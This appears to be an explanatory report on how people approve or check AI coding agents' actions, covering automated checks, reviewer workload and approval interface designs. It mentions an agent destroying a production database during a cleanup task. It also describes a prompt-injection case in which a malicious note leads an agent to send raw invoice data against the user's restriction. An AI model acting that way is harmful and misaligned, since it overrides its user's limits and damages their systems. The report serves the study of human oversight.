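Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use automated checking by default. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Users who had already set their own default kept it, though some received a one-time request to switch. Team administrators' settings also stayed in force.

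Customers on the Enterprise plan and those who use Claude through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft still had to turn on automated checking themselves. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and planned to make it the default for these customers within about a month. Its later documentation no longer limits the default to particular plans for people who run Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

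Switching from permission prompts to the check is probably an improvement for someone who clicks through prompts. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the check's rate. People who had turned the prompts off gain more, if they accept the switch, because they had no protection before. The case for switching is much weaker for someone who reads each command and looks up what it would affect, since no study has compared the check with that kind of reviewer.

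Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, which suggests that a hurried second look would add little. A person who knew that the command mattered and had time to investigate might do far better.

However, she would have to know that such a change was coming, because under the new default the agent may not ask. Grigorev thought his agent was removing duplicates, so he would have had no reason to switch to manual mode. Claude Code lets users name commands that always require their approval in any mode, so a rule for "terraform destroy" would have made the agent stop and wait. But the pause would have saved the database only if he had used it to open the state file.

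## Designs for fewer and better-timed approval requests

Coding agents can produce proposals faster than people can check them. Much of the work therefore goes unchecked unless the organisation finds more time for review or sends its reviewers fewer requests.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A colleague usually reviews a pull request before it becomes part of the product, and that review is a form of sign-off. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

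By the end of the period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 but its number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. Reviews became less thorough, and software took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | After |
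|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* also reports the fall from 89% to 68%, but it takes the figures from this study, so it is not independent confirmation.

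These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 the total had grown from 100 to 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, a ninefold increase. Reviewers left written comments on more pull requests than before, up from about 39 to 65, but the total grew much faster.

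The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. These figures are some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters. A developer undoes a change only after someone notices a fault, and one deleted database would barely change the rate. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects and outages.

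Careful review also became slower. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment previously took at least 63 hours from first code to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that thinner review is common, though its form varies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for those written with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Comments per thousand lines fell for both groups, to 46% and 36% of their early 2024 levels, respectively. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by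 people working with AI had no outside review or comment. Some of those people may have been merging code into their own small projects, where nobody else was available to review it.

### How many reviewers an organisation needs

Suppose an organisation receives 200 approval requests a day and each needs a five-minute check, for a total of 1,000 minutes of work. Each reviewer has six hours, or 360 minutes, a day for reviewing. If the organisation wants reviewers to be busy for only 75% of that time, each can do 270 minutes of checks, so it needs 3.7 reviewers, rounded up to four. Three reviewers could finish the work in their combined 1,080 minutes, but they would be busy 93% of the time.

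A standard formula from queueing theory shows why that matters:

T = s / (1 − ρ)

Here T is the average time from a request's arrival to the reviewer's answer, s is the average length of a check and ρ is the share of her time that she is busy. The formula assumes that one reviewer handles the requests in order, that they arrive at random and that some checks take much longer than others. With five-minute checks it gives these times:

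| Share of time busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 75% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 100 minutes |

Delays grow because a reviewer can't work ahead. When no requests arrive, she loses that time, and when several arrive together, all but one have to wait. The busier she is, the longer she takes to clear the backlog.

The same formula shows why protected review time needs spare capacity. If a reviewer who is busy 75% of the time spends six minutes on each check instead of five, she becomes busy 90% of the time, and the average wait for an answer rises from 20 minutes to 60. If she was already busy 95% of the time, the extra minute creates more work than she has hours for, and the queue keeps growing. If she instead cut each check from five minutes to four, the average wait would fall from 100 minutes to about 17. This puts pressure on her to hurry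 even without a quota, because everyone waiting would get answers sooner if she checked less carefully.

A manager may see the idle 25% as waste and fill it with other duties. This brings back competing demands unless the reviewer can stop the other work whenever a request arrives and leave it until she has finished the check.

Sharing one queue reduces delays without adding staff. With four reviewers, the average answer takes about 16 minutes if each has her own queue. If they share a queue and the next free reviewer takes the next request, the version of the formula for several reviewers gives about 7 minutes. With three reviewers, the averages are about 68 minutes with separate queues and 24 with a shared one. But the next free reviewer may know nothing about the project, so she may need more than five minutes to review the request. A programmer who supervises her own agent usually has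 nobody to share a queue with, so she depends more on how the requests are designed.

### Between constant prompts and none

Commercial agents offer users little choice in how approval requests work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five agents in May and June 2026, including Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The products tended towards one of two extremes, either asking the user frequently or having an AI model review actions automatically while giving the user little insight or control. In ChatGPT's chat mode, the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance.

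Researchers have proposed or tested several designs between these extremes. Most of the tests measured speed, preference or attention, and only one measured whether reviewers caught harmful actions.

| Design | What researchers measured | Tested on catching harmful actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation at chosen steps | Completion time and preference | No |
| Approval of a plan | How often users reject plans | No |
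| Requests held for a session or a natural break | Annoyance and delay, for requests held until a break | No |
| Display of consequences | Approval of harmful and harmless requests, decision time | Yes |
| Help for people doing other work | Performance on both tasks, ordinary agent errors | No |
| Minimum viewing time | Overreliance, when advice appeared after a wait | No |

### Confirmation at chosen steps

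In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate when an agent should stop and ask. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as planning a trip. When the result looked wrong, participants usually searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. An earlier check leaves less to search and redo. If an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of 8, a user who checks only at the end waits for the agent to redo seven steps, while one who checks after step 4 waits for only three.

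Each check also takes time, so the model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the expected total. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = t_check + P(no error) · V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [t_find + t_fix + t_redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user knows every step up to k is correct. The software starts from the last step and works backwards, choosing the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point. It needs estimates of how long people take to check and how often the agent gets each step right.

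Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the calculated checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but made them 4.5% slower when the mistake came late.

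The experiment therefore favours more requests than its baseline. A coding agent that asks before most commands already makes too many requests, and these results don't show that a few checkpoints could safely replace its prompts. People in the experiment also inspected steps after the agent had carried them out. That works for a wrong item in a shopping cart, but someone has to check a database deletion before it runs.

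Because the model counts only time, it could let a very reliable agent delete something irreplaceable without asking. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, but did not test this. In their study, 83% of participants agreed that checkpoints helped prevent harmful errors, though this reflects opinion rather than a measured catch rate.

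*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services' guidance for companies that build agents, similarly recommends letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter conditions for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should determine each action's category, because a language model that reads the same malicious text as the agent could be misled into rating a dangerous action as harmless.

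### Approving a plan

An agent can also present all its planned steps and ask for approval once. The user sees how the steps fit together, and because she has just set the task, she is less likely to be busy with something else. Zhou and colleagues consider this a promising way to prevent early misunderstandings, though they did not test it. How often Claude Code users reject plans doesn't show whether they notice dangerous steps.

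Approval can cover only what the plan contains, and users' instructions leave many decisions open. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a second assistant that pointed out decisions the main agent was making as it worked. Participants noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. A plan written before the work starts will probably omit some of these decisions too.

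Circumstances can also change after the user approves a plan. Grigorev would presumably have accepted a plan to remove the duplicate resources, but the danger arose partway through, when the agent replaced the state file. For a plan to work as a sign-off, the software has to stop the agent when it departs from the plan and also when the files or systems it acts on have changed. Departures are easier to detect, but in this case the agent was still nominally removing duplicates when it destroyed the originals.

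### Holding requests for a session or a break

Scheduled sessions are the most direct way to give approval requests protected review time. The software collects requests and delivers them together, so the reviewer can do other work without interruption and then focus only on review.

The main drawback of reviewing requests in scheduled sessions is delay. Suppose one reviewer receives 50 requests over a six-hour day, each needing five minutes, and holds a session every two hours. Each session then has about 17 requests. The average request waits an hour for the session to begin and about 44 minutes more for its answer. If she answered requests as they came, the average would be about 16 minutes in total. An agent can keep working during some of the delay if it has other steps that don't depend on the answer. Urgent requests need a way around the schedule, but if agents can mark their own requests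 as urgent, they may soon interrupt her as often as before.

Each session would last almost an hour and a half, longer than any in the airport field study, so the reviewer would also need breaks. Designers might be tempted to add an "approve all" button, which would turn sessions into the kind of batch signing that Cigna's former employees described. Seeing similar requests side by side might help a reviewer notice the odd one, but that is a guess. An experiment to test it would have to compare the same requests reviewed in sessions and one at a time.

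A milder version holds each request until the user reaches a natural break in her work. This would probably make requests less annoying, as in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment, and might reach programmers when they are willing to read. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and 11 said they switched to other work while an agent was running. They couldn't predict whether the agent would need five seconds or an hour, so they had no good way to plan their breaks around its questions.

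### Showing what an action would do

The design that was tested directly on harmful actions changes what the reviewer sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy complete invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

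One interface shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence about the action's combined effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also links to the recorded events that support that sentence. It doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four interfaces. The first showed a short description, as an ordinary prompt does, and the second added the exact details of the command. The third added the user's restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the new interface, contained the same facts as the log. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the pooled approval counts.

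| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds per decision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People who saw the consequence display approved less than half as many harmful requests as those who saw the short description. They were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but they were also less willing to approve requests in general, which explains why they refused a few more harmless ones.

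Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new interface than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Each group approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. An organisation that can't build the new interface could therefore get much of the benefit from a complete log, if its reviewers have time to read it.

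Reviewers need that time with either display. At the median speeds, 200 decisions would take about 54 minutes with short descriptions and 111 minutes with the consequence display. The volunteers had nothing else to do during the 20-minute session and knew they were there to judge requests. Harmful requests were also far more common than they would be at work. A programmer who wants to get back to her own code might skip the extra information, as people skip other long notices. The display therefore still needs to be tested with people who are in the middle of other work.

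The display also depends on a program that tracks where each file came from. In a separate evaluation, that program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses a link, the reviewer sees a harmless-looking summary, which may reassure her more than an ordinary prompt would. When Hossain and colleagues let the program block actions by itself, the share of harmful actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Where a rule is as clear as "summary totals only", blocking the action may therefore protect the user better than asking her.

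### Supervising an agent while doing other work

Other designs are for people who do something else while an agent runs. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small window that stays on the screen and summarises the agent's progress in a sentence. Its colour changes from green through yellow and orange to red as the agent makes more mistakes in a row, and the agent pauses at red. When the user returns, the agent waits while she gets a spoken or written summary, with pictures, of what it did. This summary is similar to the resumption cues in the laboratory experiments.

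In a test of Sidekick, thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They did better overall with Sidekick than when they worked alone or got text updates from the agent, and they did no worse at the arithmetic. They also dealt with more of the agent's errors.

These errors were mostly failed clicks and wrong entries, which the warning colours suit well. The software checks screenshots from before and after each action against the user's request or the agent's goal. A harmful action that achieves the agent's goal could therefore leave the window green. The window also turns yellow only after more than three errors in a row, so a single disastrous command wouldn't trigger it. Chang and colleagues have a good way to show that an agent is stuck, but users need a different alarm when a confident agent is about to delete the wrong database.

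Pu and colleagues' second assistant addresses the same situation by giving people something useful to do alongside the running agent. Participants switched away less and felt their attention was less fragmented, but they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the assistant's suggestions related to the agent's task. For a reviewer already near her limit, the extra workload could cancel the benefit.

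### Three months of oversight work

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so they can't show whether people stay attentive once a design is familiar. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Alongside their teaching, the tutors read conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. This was real, repetitive checking work, but it was not sign-off, because the conversations had already taken place.

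Five conversations a week is a light load, and the tutors found the work mostly tolerable. They complained that it was repetitive, that they had little contact with students or one another, and that they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers used the feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer first wanted to check its quality.

The researchers then made six changes to the interface, with mixed success. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on and made the work more stimulating. This fits the earlier grading workshops, where Faas and colleagues found that people would rather look for the AI's weak spots and borderline cases than check every answer. A feature for sharing conversations with other tutors gave them a sense of community. But the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered, and the researchers conclude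 that a better interface can't solve this if nobody acts on the feedback.

The study did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, and eight people on one course can't represent reviewers in general. But it suggests that a manageable workload is not enough to keep people interested. An organisation could tell reviewers what happened after they refused a request, which takes little effort and gives them a reason to keep looking. A filter is riskier for sign-off than for the tutors' job, because someone still has to decide on the uninteresting requests.

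### A minimum viewing time

Software can also disable the "approve" button for a set time to prevent reflexive approval. Pu and colleagues cite research in which deliberate delays encouraged people to reflect and reduced overreliance. In the meal experiment, however, people waited 30 seconds before seeing the machine's answer, whereas a reviewer waiting for the button has already seen the proposed action. She may look at something else while she waits, in which case the delay adds an interruption.

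A fixed minimum review time also delays harmless requests as long as dangerous ones. At Cigna, a ten-second minimum would have turned the reported 100 hours of work on 300,000 denials into 833 hours without showing a doctor any patient's record. The delay makes more sense for a few irreversible actions, with a length based on how long careful reviewers need to find the relevant evidence. It should apply only to approval, so that a reviewer who sees the danger can refuse immediately.

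It is unclear whether any AI developer has published a minimum review time or reserved hours for review. AWS's guidance includes neither, though it warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends a maximum response time, after which the request should go to another reviewer or the software should default to a safe choice, usually blocking the action. This deadline puts less pressure on the reviewer than most, since running out of time doesn't allow the agent to proceed.
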